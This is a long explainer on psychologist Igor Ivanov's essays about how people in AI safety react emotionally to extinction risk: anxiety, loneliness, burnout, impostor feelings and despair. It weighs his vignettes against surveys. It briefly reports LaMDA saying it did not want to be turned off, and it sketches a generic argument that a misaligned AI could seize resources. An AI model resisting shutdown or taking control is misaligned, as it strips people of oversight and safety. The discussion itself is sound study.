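# Igor Ivanov on how people react emotionally to AI risk

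## Who Igor Ivanov is and what his posts rest on

Igor Ivanov is a clinical psychologist and psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. In 2023 he began posting essays on how people react emotionally to the idea that AI could end humanity. Some of the people he describes accept the danger and suffer because of it, while others dismiss it or believe it without feeling much. He wrote for readers who already knew the debate.

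The danger concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The argument for catastrophe is roughly that companies are trying to build AGI, and systems far more capable than any person may follow. Nobody has a dependable way to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, which is called alignment. A very capable system with some other aim could take control of resources that people need, and people might be unable to regain it. The risk of extinction, or of permanent ruin of humanity's future, is called existential risk, or x-risk. People who accept the argument still disagree about how likely catastrophe is and about timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AGI will arrive. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely is informally called a "doomer", and Ivanov calls himself one.

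A person can take the risk seriously on much weaker premises. *The basic argument for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the premise that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of such AI within five years, and concludes that the risk warrants urgent investigation. A reader objected that the starting probability for any single decade should be far below 1%, and that language models are no evidence for raising it because they lack abilities AGI would need. The objection depends mostly on the second claim, which further progress in AI could overturn.

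Ivanov posted mainly on LessWrong, a public forum for essays on reasoning and AI, and copied several posts to the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site about how to do the most good. Readers of both sites vote on posts, and the votes add up to a score in points. LessWrong users were already discussing how to live with the expectation of disaster when Ivanov joined the conversation as a clinician. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2023), a compilation that reached 271 points, included advice from Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder and one of the best-known doomers, to concentrate on "dying with dignity". It also included a post by a user called Valentine, who offered frightened readers a way to disengage from the subject entirely.

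### From psychotherapy to AI safety

Ivanov came to the subject through a news story. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, published a conversation with LaMDA, one of the company's language models, and said the model was conscious. Its replies included statements that it had feelings and did not want to be turned off. Ivanov read the conversation, wondered how soon such systems would outgrow human control, and became extremely anxious. He asked the data scientists and other technical people he knew about it. Most told him it was no big deal, for reasons he found superficial.

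Before this he had worked with people dying of cancer, which he draws on in *Impending AGI doesn't make everything else unimportant*. He had lived in Russia before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By the second half of 2023 Ivanov was living in the UK and answering a call on LessWrong for therapists who understood alignment. He was also trying to build a second career as an independent AI governance researcher, and found the competition fierce. Later he moved to testing AI models and built BioLP-bench, which measures how well they understand written biology lab protocols.

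Ivanov belongs to the group he describes. He had felt the fear himself and had looked for work in the same crowded field as his clients. That surely helps him get people to talk, and it must also affect what he notices.

### The posts in order

Six pieces of writing make up the material:

- An interview study of people new to AI safety, from earlier in 2023, in which Ivanov asked 14 of them about their problems.
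- *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, 18 August 2023: six sketches of distress among people who accept the risk.
- *Impending AGI doesn't make everything else unimportant*, 4 September 2023: on the feeling that ordinary life has lost its point.
- *Let's talk about Impostor syndrome in AI safety*, 22 September 2023: on the persistent belief that one is less able than others think, despite evidence of competence.
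- *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, after 22 September 2023: sketches of people who avoid or reject the idea.
- A dialogue with Joep Meindertsma, founder of the campaign group PauseAI, on the psychology of both camps. It followed the five-reasons post, and the two men spoke after the British government's AI summit of November 2023, which Ivanov mentions as recent.

The August post was the most successful, with 148 points on LessWrong, about five times the score of either September post (29 for the one on meaning, 30 for the one on impostor syndrome). An audio version also went out as a podcast. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the impostor post got 4 points. Several readers of the August post recognized themselves in it. One found it weird to match every symptom on the list, and another called the sketch of burnout "remarkably accurate" and asked for a guide to managing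 it. These readers had chosen to open a post about mental health problems in their own field, so their agreement is only modest evidence for Ivanov's account.

### The fourteen interviews

The interview study is the only one of the six posts that describes its method. Ivanov had looked for in-depth research on the difficulties newcomers face and found none. He interviewed 14 people, most of whom had become interested in AI safety between 6 and 18 months earlier. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning he had a script but could depart from it. He wanted ideas for projects that would help the field grow, and mental health was not the focus.

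Nearly half of the 14 reported some anxiety or depressive symptoms, from mild to debilitating. Others reported no AGI-related anxiety. Their timelines ranged from several years to several decades. Some thought humanity was basically doomed, while others put the chance of doom below 10%. In a few cases, fear had affected practical decisions. One person made only short-term investments, and several were unsure whether to have children.

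Problems with work were more common. Only 2 of the 14 had a financially stable job in the field, although many had applied for numerous fellowships and positions. Two people did not know how to earn money from AI safety and carried on because they could afford to. Almost all said the field was hard to navigate, particularly for people from unusual backgrounds such as psychology or product management. One wanted to do interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and believed that only people at a handful of organizations like OpenAI and Anthropic were qualified to guide it. Interviewees praised the career advice of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours and an introductory course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, but both turned away most applicants. Some interviewees also found the community friendly and willing to help.

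Almost half had nobody around them who shared their interest. Nearly everyone living outside the US and the UK mentioned this, and some thought a career in AI safety would mean moving to one of those countries.

Ivanov's proposals responded more to the job market than to the fear. He wanted growth in the existing programs, more mentorship for people past the beginner stage, and a scheme for moderately experienced people to advise complete beginners. He thought distress got less attention than it deserved, and he offered to talk to any doomer whose mental health or life choices had suffered.

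Ivanov names two biases in his sample. Most interviewees came from one Slack workspace, "AI alignment", which people tend to find only after learning something about the field, so he suspects he missed very recent arrivals and people with a casual interest. His invitation also said he wanted to ask about problems, which may have put off people who had none. The second bias raises the share of interviewees who report problems. The first probably does too, at least by leaving out people with a casual interest, who have less at stake.

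He also chose not to calculate percentages for particular responses, because 14 people are too few for meaningful statistics and the figures might mislead. The uncertainty is indeed large. If "nearly half" means six people, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 21% to about 67%, and for the two with stable jobs it runs from about 4% to 40%. Those ranges assume a random sample, which this was not. The group was also too mixed in country, background and employment for him to find patterns within any part of it. The 14 conversations still show that anxiety, insecure work and isolation all occurred among newcomers in 2023, and each came up repeatedly.

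### Clients, disguises and invented people

The later posts rest on weaker evidence. Ivanov usually relies on vignettes, short stories about invented or disguised people. In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the six-issues post, he says he anonymized and changed every example so that nobody could recognize the people in them. A therapist has to do this, but it means readers can't check a case or tell which details came from a client.

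The changes can be large. In the August post, a character called Ezra has done university research on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Every AI safety organization he applies to rejects him, and he takes a job elsewhere. In the impostor-syndrome post five weeks later, Ezra has a master's degree in public policy and wins a fellowship at a major AI governance organization. Both Ezras feel inferior to the brilliant people around them, and Ivanov presumably took that feeling from life. The biographies are just a way to present it, so Ezra's 80-hour weeks, and the demanding parents whom Ivanov suggests as one possible cause of the syndrome, shouldn't be treated as findings about anyone.

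Ivanov's stories draw on a sample of clients that he called small and obviously biased. He told Meindertsma that he was working with several from the AI safety community, and he had not systematically classified their problems. Outsiders can verify little about these clients. Soon after the August post, Ivanov offered it to LessWrong readers as "indirect proof" that he really had such clients.

He makes one comparison that goes beyond single cases. The title of the August post calls the six issues "specific to AI safety". A reader outside the field replied that he had practically all of them and asked what "specific" was supposed to mean. Ivanov answered that the problems "are not unique to AI safety" but that he saw them far more often in these clients than in his others. This claim is more modest and more believable than the title, but it still compares only people who sought therapy, and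 it relies on his memory of them.

Selection can distort such a comparison badly. If one in ten AI safety workers had a problem that made them five times as likely to consult Ivanov, about 36% of his clients from the field would have it. He was also known there as the therapist who wrote about these problems, and he ended several posts with an offer of professional help, so people who recognized themselves in the posts had more reason than others to contact him.

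*5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* rests even less on his clinical work. His clients from the field are people who work on AI safety, and most of them are anxious about extinction. The post's characters are invented. They include a manager at a technology giant and a machine learning scientist in denial, who give talks at the same conference, and a software developer who listens to a podcast hosted by two of the other characters. Ivanov told one commenter that he was only describing his observations, and he may well have met these attitudes, for instance among the technical friends he consulted in 2022. But he also gives his characters inner motives, in one case tied to a cold mother, and an author can always make an invented person's motive fit. He says in the post that rational arguments for dismissing the risk exist and that he is leaving them aside.

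The vignettes are still useful. A good one establishes that a reaction occurs and describes it closely enough for other people to recognize, much as a single case report in medicine can alert doctors to a condition they had not thought to look for. But it can't show how common the reaction is. Ivanov opens the impostor post by calling the syndrome quite common in AI safety, then tells the story of one man. A commenter replied that it is common in all fields, and nothing in the post could settle whether it is more common in AI safety than in, say, law.

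Estimating rates requires a survey, and a small one was released in 2026. Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org, presented it on an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded that June (Rodriguez, 2026). According to *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem seem...* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, 60% of the 80 respondents reported impostor syndrome and 59% reported burnout. The respondents had also selected themselves, and some worked on animal welfare or other causes, so these figures are not rates for people in AI safety.

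The causes of the distress are even harder to establish, and commenters on that post disagreed about them. One reader compared the results with studies of early-career academics, found several of the rates similar, and suspected that long hours, status competition and career uncertainty explained much of the distress. The reader added that blaming the end of the world is the more flattering explanation. Another replied that academia has bad pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded, so similar rates would suggest that the work itself adds some burden. A third disputed that premise, citing evidence that much of the field relies on short fellowships and temporary grants. Ivanov's own interviews give the third comment some support, since only two of the 14 people he interviewed had stable work. This also meant he could not separate fear of AI from the strain of looking for a job.

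## Anxiety, isolation and burnout among people who accept the risk

In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, Ivanov calls AI safety an unusual field because many people in it think it may be the most important work there is, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive or whether anyone will be able to align it. He adds that the general public "mostly doesn't care that much" and that newcomers have a hard time getting jobs. He then sketches six people whose distress comes from these conditions. One of them, Alex, stops seeing the point of anything except AGI. The other five are afraid, lonely, exhausted, intimidated or unsure of their own judgment.

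One commenter thought all six problems followed from a single belief, that nothing has value except through its effect on AGI. That explanation fits Alex and Dmitry, a student who works until he collapses. It is weaker for Ezra, who doubts his own ability, and for Francesca, who has started to doubt the danger.

### Bella and the therapist who calls her fear irrational

Bella is an anxious person who has recently learned that nobody knows for sure how to align AGI. She feels she can do nothing about it, and she can't tell whether she has one year or five. She also fears a "takeoff", a jump in AI abilities so fast that nobody would understand what was happening. Ivanov attributes the problem to the combination of uncertainty and lack of control.

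A woman who is anxious about AI risk sees a psychotherapist, who treats her fear as irrational. This makes her more anxious, and she concludes that even her therapist doesn't understand her. In *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), Greenberg described how this can happen. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which tries to change habits of thought and behaviour, includes an exercise in which the client weighs the evidence for and against a worrying thought. The exercise often helps someone who takes an unanswered text as a sign that a friend has stopped liking them. But people who worry about existential risk have usually weighed the evidence already and found it worrying, so a therapist who proposes the exercise mainly reveals that they don't share the worry.

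A reader asked Ivanov how to find a local therapist who wouldn't take talk of x-risk as a sign of schizophrenia or paranoia. Someone answered that public statements, news coverage and polls had already made the worry respectable, and that only "a very bad professional" would suspect paranoia mainly because of it. This may be right about diagnosis, but Bella's therapist never calls her paranoid and still fails to help her.

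A coach who works with people in AI safety discussed this second difficulty on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. The coach argued that clients can spend most of a session explaining why computing power matters or why a particular failure is plausible before they get to how they feel. Conversations with friends similarly turn into a 20-minute lecture or reassurance that somebody surely has this under control. The coach knew of no study of the problem, reasoned largely by analogy with climate anxiety, and disclosed a professional interest.

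Explaining AI risk to a therapist is probably a real burden, but a client who stays with one therapist has to do it only a few times. Greenberg also thinks a listener needs much less background than this. He advises people with sceptical friends to describe how the work affects them and leave out the facts about AI. It is also unclear whether a shortage of informed help is the main obstacle. Another coach, with nearly five years in practice, had received perhaps a dozen enquiries from the effective altruism community outside its conferences, although one directory for that community lists 80 providers.

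### Whether worry can simply be dropped

One commenter on Ivanov's post called worry a "terrible habit" that helps nobody reach any goal. The commenter advised people who care about AI safety to analyze the problem, plan and work on it, and think about something else in their free time, and saw no downside to this. In a reply, someone compared the advice to Stoic philosophy.

The advice assumes that people can stop worrying by deciding to. Ivanov disagrees, at least about the related fear of what colleagues think. He says nobody can shed that fear in a week after practising it for years. Greenberg calls himself a worrier and expects to remain one, with better tools. He also says that fear prepares people for drastic action, so it is useful in a short emergency but harmful when it lasts for years. He borrows a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns in which a dial sets how much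 fear you feel. Rodriguez, who had tended to see constant fear as proportionate to the danger, chose a setting far below the current one but above zero. That seems a more sensible and achievable target than the commenter's.

Some worry also persists because people mistake it for a precaution. In the full 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg describes a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. Before each trip the friend keeps checking the weather, and he cancels if it looks doubtful, so he never learns that flying is safe without constant checking. Greenberg thinks following every piece of AI news works the same way. Rodriguez points out that flying really is safe, whereas existential risk is a real danger, but she accepts the weaker claim that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg recommends choosing a few trusted sources and checking them deliberately.

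Some respondents to Greenberg's survey said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, which supports Ivanov's view that lack of control contributes to the distress. Such work offers little relief to people who have no way to contribute. One parent in the comments learned how serious the threat was only after having a second child. The parent wasn't a researcher, saw nothing that would keep the children safe, and could not stop feeling responsible for their future suffering. The parent already called this thought irrational, so another argument against it would probably not have helped.

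### Caring on a different scale

One commenter made a more technical suggestion, that people suffer because they fail to adjust their sense of value when they learn that the stakes are larger than they had believed. The first of two steps in this adjustment is to reset the zero point, the state of the world that counts as neutral, to the world as it is now. Greenberg illustrates the same idea with a bank balance of $7,000, which feels terrible to someone who has just lost $3,000 and wonderful to someone who has just gained $3,000.

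The second step is to shrink the scale, which the commenter illustrated with an example from another user, philip_b. Suppose you think the best you can do with your life is to save one to ten people in poor countries, and each life saved feels like +1, so the most you can hope for is +10. Then you come to believe that you could save a million lives in the far future. On the old scale that would be +1,000,000, which is more than anyone can feel. So you let the million lives count as +10, and a single life then counts as +1/100,000.

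In theory, this doesn't change any decisions. *Choosing the Zero Point*, an essay on the same idea, explains that adding a constant to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, doesn't change how the options rank, so two lives still count for more than one.

But everything has to shrink by the same factor. Suppose a good dinner was worth 0.01 on the old scale, a hundredth of a life. If you rescale only lives, the dinner becomes worth as much as 1,000 lives. If you rescale the dinner too, it falls to one ten-millionth of a unit, and ordinary pleasures nearly vanish, which is close to what troubles Alex. The method works as arithmetic, but I see no reason to expect feelings to follow it so exactly. Its more modest practical use is to let a person admit that a problem is enormous without trying to feel something equally enormous. The commenter wanted advocates to make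 their case this way by asking people to care less about other problems instead of more about a new one.

### Chang and the indifferent relatives

Chang is a machine learning scientist who studies the inner workings of AI models. AI safety has become part of his identity, and he has a paperclip tattoo that refers to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. He lives far from where most of the field works and has nobody nearby to discuss it with. At his aunt's birthday party he talks to his family about alignment. They are a little curious but don't care very much, and Chang decides that they just don't get it. Their reaction would be a friendly one toward most jobs, but it hurts him because he has so little in his life besides AI safety.

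In a survey of people pursuing AI safety careers in Australia and New Zealand, 26 of the 36 who answered the question felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes. Ivanov had found the same isolation in his interviews with newcomers.

One commenter questioned Ivanov's explanation that outsiders care little. They had felt alienated only until they started a project and began talking to people, and had found those outside technology surprisingly receptive when the subject came up naturally and in down-to-earth terms. Another person replied that such talks were like conversations about global warming, which they themselves would call an important issue but not put much effort into fighting.

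Polling supports both of them. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026 the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Ivanov's description of the public therefore looks too bleak for 2023, when a large minority was already concerned, and more so now that a majority of liberals are. But telling a pollster that you are concerned takes little effort, and people who do so may still change the subject at a birthday party. Chang would find more relatives who agree with him today, but the polling doesn't show whether more of them would want to talk about it.

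### Dmitry and work without an edge

Dmitry is an undergraduate who thinks AI safety is the most important thing in his life, and he is always working on it or thinking about it. Ivanov says Dmitry fails to compartmentalize, or keep the subject apart from the rest of his life. He burns out and at first doesn't understand what has happened. He then becomes depressed because he can't work on AI safety, and because it matters so much to him, having to rest feels like a failure.

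*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a first-hand account from August 2026, describes a similar case at Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area. A well-connected newcomer arrived for a summer residency ready to make a major life change, burned out quickly, and moved back toward a conventional career. The cause seemed to be more than workload. People at Constellation discussed AI over lunch, and those who lived with colleagues also discussed it at home. A senior program manager suggested that burnout can be high even among people with moderate hours, because someone who thinks the work reduces existential risk always has another reason to continue. For one of Greenberg's respondents, "no amount of work registers as enough".

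This complicates the remedy for Chang. Several of Ivanov's interviewees thought an AI safety career would mean moving to a country where the field is concentrated. Moving could end the loneliness, but it could also take someone away from the last people who would talk about something other than AI risk.

Greenberg argues against overwork by appealing to the worker's own goal. An Olympic athlete who cares only about winning still rests, because training at the limit every day leads to injury. The same reasoning counts against the cycles of frantic effort and collapse that the therapists Rodriguez consulted often see. This is a good argument for Dmitry, since he can accept it without caring any less about AI. But if rest is justified only by the work it makes possible, he still has to ask whether each free evening helps his work enough.

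### Ezra and the fear of not being good enough

Ezra wants to work on AI safety but finds everyone in the field so talented that he hardly dares to try. Ivanov wrote a separate post about this feeling, *Let's talk about Impostor syndrome in AI safety*, in which a second version of Ezra wins a governance fellowship. On his first day he has ideas but keeps quiet for fear of looking naive. His supervisor asks him to research AI regulation in China, a topic new to him, and he spends hours searching online to avoid asking questions. He corrects his slides until the last moment, then studies his colleagues' faces. When the supervisor says "Good job", Ezra takes it for politeness.

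Ivanov gives two causes. The nearer one is that Ezra directs all his attention at winning approval. He can never be completely sure that others are satisfied, so more work always seems necessary and no result is good enough. Silence makes this worse, because he hides his questions and loses the chance to learn that people would have welcomed them. The more distant cause lies in childhood, with parents who showed approval only for impressive achievements or convinced the child that he was worse than others. Ivanov leaves that to professional help and offers three pieces of advice about the first:

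1. Replace the goal of impressing people with one that Ezra controls, such as his own growth, and keep a journal of it. He might write that over the past month he has become better at spotting weak statistics, small samples and conflicts of interest in research papers.
2. Attend to the present task, with meditation as one way to practise. Ivanov compares Ezra to a chess player who worries about the impression he is making on his opponent and the audience.
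3. Expect slow progress. Like someone trying to lose weight, Ezra has to make the effort now and may notice nothing for a month or two.

The journal is the most convincing of these, since it gives Ezra evidence of his ability that doesn't depend on reading faces. Ivanov supports the second piece of advice by saying that the brain can either focus on a task or emotionally evaluate other events, but not both at once. That is too strong, since people can work while worried, but the advice depends only on the weaker claim that worry competes with work for attention. Ivanov reports no results from clients who tried any of this advice.

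One reader had heard that nobody is qualified for work that is truly new, so feeling unqualified isn't a sign of being an impostor. Another pointed out that anyone surrounded by competent people from several fields will constantly notice skills they lack, even when they contribute just as much.

None of this helps the first Ezra much. Every organization he applied to turned him down, and his doubts are partly based on those rejections, which are weaker evidence about him than he thinks. Zsolt Kelly Bene, commenting on the 2026 survey results, cited an acceptance rate of roughly 15% in 2024 at MATS, a prominent training program for AI safety researchers, and of 4 to 7% more recently. A program that rejects more than nine applicants in ten must turn away many able people. Ezra needs to know that, and he also needs an income.

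The field's habits of criticism can add to the feeling. One commenter described a sense that all alignment work was fragile. People worried that talking to politicians or urging employees of AI companies to change jobs might backfire, and some wondered whether to attempt anything because they expected to be dead weight. The commenter thought this caution had spread to areas where trial and error would do no harm. Another replied that LessWrong users criticize almost every line of alignment research as useless at best and harmful at worst, and admitted to having joined in. A newcomer found the community less supportive than other technical fields and was questioning whether to stay. Criticism is still needed because some safety research may be useless or help the wrong side, but critics can at least distinguish weak ideas from dangerous ones.

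### Francesca and the unworried experts

Francesca, an academic computer scientist who knows machine learning but doesn't specialize in it, finds the arguments for existential risk solid. She sees that some leading researchers are worried, while many others aren't and regard doomers as weirdos. She still can't fault the arguments, but social pressure sometimes makes her think the problem may not be so serious.

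Ivanov presents this confusion as a mental health issue, and it may well be painful, but it is also partly reasonable. If people who know more than you remain unconvinced, that is some evidence that you have missed something, and Greenberg recommends holding such beliefs a little loosely for this reason. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the experts have studied the argument or merely find it embarrassing. Ivanov doesn't ask which is true of Francesca's experts, and counting opinions can't settle it. In 2025, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported on a University College London survey put to more than 4,000 researchers, which suggested that most were not concerned. Someone in Francesca's position today would therefore still have plenty of unworried colleagues. She could make progress by asking a few of them which step of the argument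 they reject.

### Are these problems special to AI safety?

After a reader from outside the field reported having all six problems, Ivanov claimed only that these problems are far more common among his AI safety clients than among his other clients. Greenberg's survey is the best newer evidence, but it can test this claim only indirectly.

Clearer Thinking, Greenberg's organization, ran an anonymous survey of people who worked, or had once worked, on "high-impact problems", including climate change and global health as well as AI safety. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45 and with less than ten years in their field. Including former workers was sensible, because a survey of current staff would miss anyone who had left because of distress. But the invitation said the survey was about psychological challenges, so people without any had less reason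 to respond. Participants chose their psychological challenges from a list, and the median person chose six. 52% said these challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately.

The results depend a good deal on how the questions were worded. From a list, 32% chose loneliness or isolation and 28% chose relationship difficulties, but only about 13% mentioned either when describing their challenges in their own words. A question about how hard the work had been on people's mental health had no option for "it helped", and a couple of respondents complained about this, saying the work had helped them.

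Item by item, the comparison with early-career academics looks like this:

| Problem | Survey respondents, 2026 | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 49% of PhD students reported a long-hours culture at their university |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students had frequent impostor thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
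| Depression | 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% of doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over mental health |

The left-hand figures are mostly higher, but they also count milder trouble, because respondents only had to choose "anxiety or worry" from a list, not meet a clinical threshold. Greenberg found that very few of his respondents seemed to have an anxiety or depressive disorder, so the PhD students may be worse off by a more comparable measure.

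This is compatible with Ivanov's reply. These problems could be far more common among his AI safety clients than among his other clients and still be ordinary for an ambitious research career, since his other clients are presumably not all young people competing fiercely for short research posts. The figures don't support the stronger reading of his title, that fear of AGI produces a kind of distress that other demanding work does not. A fair test would compare AI safety workers' answers with those of researchers of similar ages, hours and contracts to the same questions. Even drawing the sample would be difficult, because Bene couldn't find a census of the field that separates stable jobs from fellowships and temporary grants.

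## Despair, and whether life keeps its meaning if AGI is near

Alex is the only character in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (August 2023) whose problem is despair. Ivanov wrote a few lines about Alex in that post and devoted most of a second post, *Impending AGI doesn't make everything else unimportant* (September 2023), to him.

### How Alex gives things up

Alex is a machine learning researcher at a startup that develops anti-aging drugs. He becomes interested in AI safety, decides that AGI is close, and reasons roughly like this:

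1. AGI will arrive before his work pays off.
2. It will either destroy humanity or develop much better anti-aging drugs than his company can.
3. If it destroys humanity, his drugs will help nobody.
4. If it develops better drugs, nobody will need his.
5. So his work is useless either way.

He loses his motivation and quits, which he can afford to do because he has investments. His conclusion follows from the premises. New drugs commonly take ten years or more to reach patients, so someone who expects AGI in five years has good reason to doubt that the job is worth doing. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which Ivanov leaves unstated.

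Alex then applies the same thought to other parts of his life. He used to run because it felt good and kept him healthy. Long-term health now seems pointless to him, since in 20 years he expects to be either dead or in the care of something that can repair his body. Running still feels good, but with half his motivation gone he has to force himself, and staying home with Netflix is easier. He also loses the educational podcasts he used to listen to on his runs. One day while flossing, he wonders whether he needs to care about the state of his teeth in 20 years. Eventually he can't say why he should bother with anything that used to fill his life, and he becomes depressed.

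The argument is weaker when extended to dental care and running, because neglected teeth can hurt well before 20 years are up and running was enjoyable at the time. A commenter with terminal cancer, who had believed in AGI doom since long before the diagnosis, said neither prospect had caused depression. This person also made no long-term investments, but thought looking after your health was always worthwhile because it directly improves quality of life.

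A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum added that nobody should believe anything with 100% certainty. AI may not have changed everything in 20 years, and if there is some chance of an indefinite lifespan, it is worth reaching it in good health. Suppose Alex is 80% sure that AGI will make the future state of his teeth irrelevant. Flossing then keeps a fifth of its long-term value and takes only a couple of minutes a day. His job also keeps a fifth of its value, but it takes 40 hours a week that he could spend on something else, so it may make sense for him to quit the job but keep flossing.

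*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* starts from nearly the same dilemma, and its first piece of advice is to take the family trip to Italy now. If AGI goes well, the money saved will add little to a much richer life, and if it goes badly, there may be no trip at all. The author warns against maxing out credit cards because of this. Short timelines are a reason to care more about the present, so they give Alex more reason to go for an enjoyable run today.

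Ivanov opens the September post with a memory from Richard Feynman, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb. In a New York restaurant, Feynman thought about how far the damage from a Hiroshima bomb would reach. When he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were crazy to make new things. Ivanov ends the quotation there, but a commenter supplied the rest, in which Feynman says that almost forty years had passed, that he had been wrong to think bridges were useless, and that he was glad other people had gone ahead. One mistaken forecast doesn't refute Alex's, and Feynman could look back on his only because the war never came. But building bridges made sense even when the danger was real, since a bridge is useful in every year without a war.

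Ivanov describes Alex's decline under the heading "Meaninglessness causes depression". In a later conversation with the founder of PauseAI (Meindertsma and Ivanov, in *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*), he was less sure which caused which, and suggested that depressed people may also be more prone to believe that everyone will die. Alex's story fits both accounts. Losing interest in things one used to enjoy is a central symptom of depression, and giving up exercise tends to make depression worse. If the depression came first, Alex may need treatment more than a better argument.

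### Ivanov's answer

Ivanov doesn't dispute Alex's forecast. He argues that Alex could live well even if it were correct:

1. Life never had an objective meaning, so AGI can't take one away.
2. Invented meaning is enough for a good life.
3. People can find it even when they have a short and painful time left.
4. So Alex can find it too, in things that matter now.

He gives two philosophical terms his own loose definitions. "Nihilism" is the first premise plus the belief that nobody can do anything about it, which he thinks may be technically true but leads straight to misery. "Existentialism" is the first premise plus the second. This is more comfortable than the existentialism of Jean-Paul Sartre, its best-known advocate, who stressed how heavily people are responsible for the values they choose. A commenter came closer to Sartre, saying that inventing meaning is only one step and that a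 lasting sense of meaning comes from taking on responsibility and making sacrifices for others.

Ivanov supports the first premise by arguing that people are products of random mutation and natural selection, and that friendship and helping others are only proxy goals that serve to spread genes. The Effective Altruism Forum reader rightly wanted a better argument. Natural selection also gave people the ability to count, but that doesn't show arithmetic is made up. A more careful argument is that selection would have made people value friendship whether or not it had objective value, so their valuing it is poor evidence that it does. This leaves open whether friendship has objective value, but Ivanov doesn't need to settle that, because if it does, Alex has even more reason to look after his friends.

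Ivanov uses Leo Tolstoy to show that the problem is older than AGI. Tolstoy asked whether life had any purpose that his inevitable death would not destroy, found none, and came close to suicide. Ivanov therefore calls Alex's trouble an "exacerbated version" of an old one. But Tolstoy's example doesn't fit the second premise well, because he found his way out through religious faith, which he didn't think he had invented.

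The second premise rests mainly on a thought experiment. If 22 people are put on a grass field with a ball and no instructions, they will probably sit around waiting for it to end. If they are told to play football and win, they concentrate, go through emotional dramas and bond with their teammates. The rules are arbitrary, since no law of nature forbids picking up the ball, but the players have a good time anyway. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a purpose must be built into the universe before it can absorb people. It is less clear that Alex can do the same while depressed and without 21 other people who already care about the score. Ivanov thinks he can with some effort, because people readily create meaning and we know roughly what they find meaningful.

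### One death and everyone's death

Ivanov's best evidence comes from his earlier work with people dying of cancer. They knew that only pain and death lay ahead, but some of them found a lot of meaning in easing the suffering around them. Some tried to make sure that their families would manage, emotionally and financially, and would remember them with a smile, while others helped fellow patients. Ivanov doesn't say how many found meaning this way or how they differed from those who didn't, so his evidence supports the third premise only as a claim about what can happen.

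A larger problem with the comparison to AGI is that much of what these patients cared about depended on other people outliving them. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live long lives and die peacefully, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days later. He expects that many people would lose their motivation, including cancer researchers and engineers who make bridges safer in earthquakes, examples that almost exactly match Alex's job and Feynman's bridge.

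Scheffler argues that grief for loved ones can't be the whole explanation, because the reaction persists when nobody dies early. His second case, from a P. D. James novel, is a world in which humanity has become infertile. Everyone lives out a natural life, but he thinks much of what people do would still come to seem pointless. The prospect of one's own death doesn't usually have this effect, so if he is right, Alex faces something that Tolstoy and the cancer patients did not.

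People who believe in AI doom disagree about how it compares with ordinary mortality. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* quotes Matthew Gray, a board member at the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, who has multiple sclerosis (MS) and counts AI as his third terminal condition, after MS and aging. On this view, AI risk is a much worse version of a problem everyone already has. A reader could not sympathize with this view at all, because they had taken comfort in the thought that people would remember their work, and an apocalypse would wipe out both the work and the people.

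Travis Timmerman's *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* supports Ivanov better than the cancer patients do. Timmerman grants that cancer research would lose most of its value if there were no future generations, but thinks most people's projects mainly serve people who are already alive. In his example, Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph it. If she learns halfway through that humanity has become infertile, the same guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much, so Timmerman sees no good reason for her to value it less. People who lose a project can often find another that is just as meaningful, and may reasonably keep lamenting the first.

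The two examples at the end of Ivanov's post fit this well. Alex hasn't spoken to his brother for years, since they fought over their mother's inheritance. He gets in touch, finds that his brother regrets the quarrel too, and puts time into the friendship. He also volunteers with homeless people, helping them find work and housing, because they need help now however near AGI is. Both projects keep nearly all their value if the world has five years left. But Ivanov invented the story, including the brother's warm response, and he reports no client who recovered like this.

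Timmerman also assumes that everyone in the infertile world lives out a natural life and that society holds together. An AI catastrophe would kill people early, and neither his argument nor Ivanov's shows, or is meant to show, that this would be any less bad.

Some projects are also much harder to replace than a job. Nikola Jurkovic, in *Mourning a life without AI*, thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years, and sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years. He had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's and now thinks he probably won't. The parent of a two-year-old replied that they would still have loved those two years if the world ended tomorrow. Another commenter wanted a stronger presumption that things stay the same. But Jurkovic would mourn even if all went well. He expects that a good future could offer him a simulated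 version of the family life he wanted, but that doesn't feel to him like the real thing.

### A good future with nothing left to do

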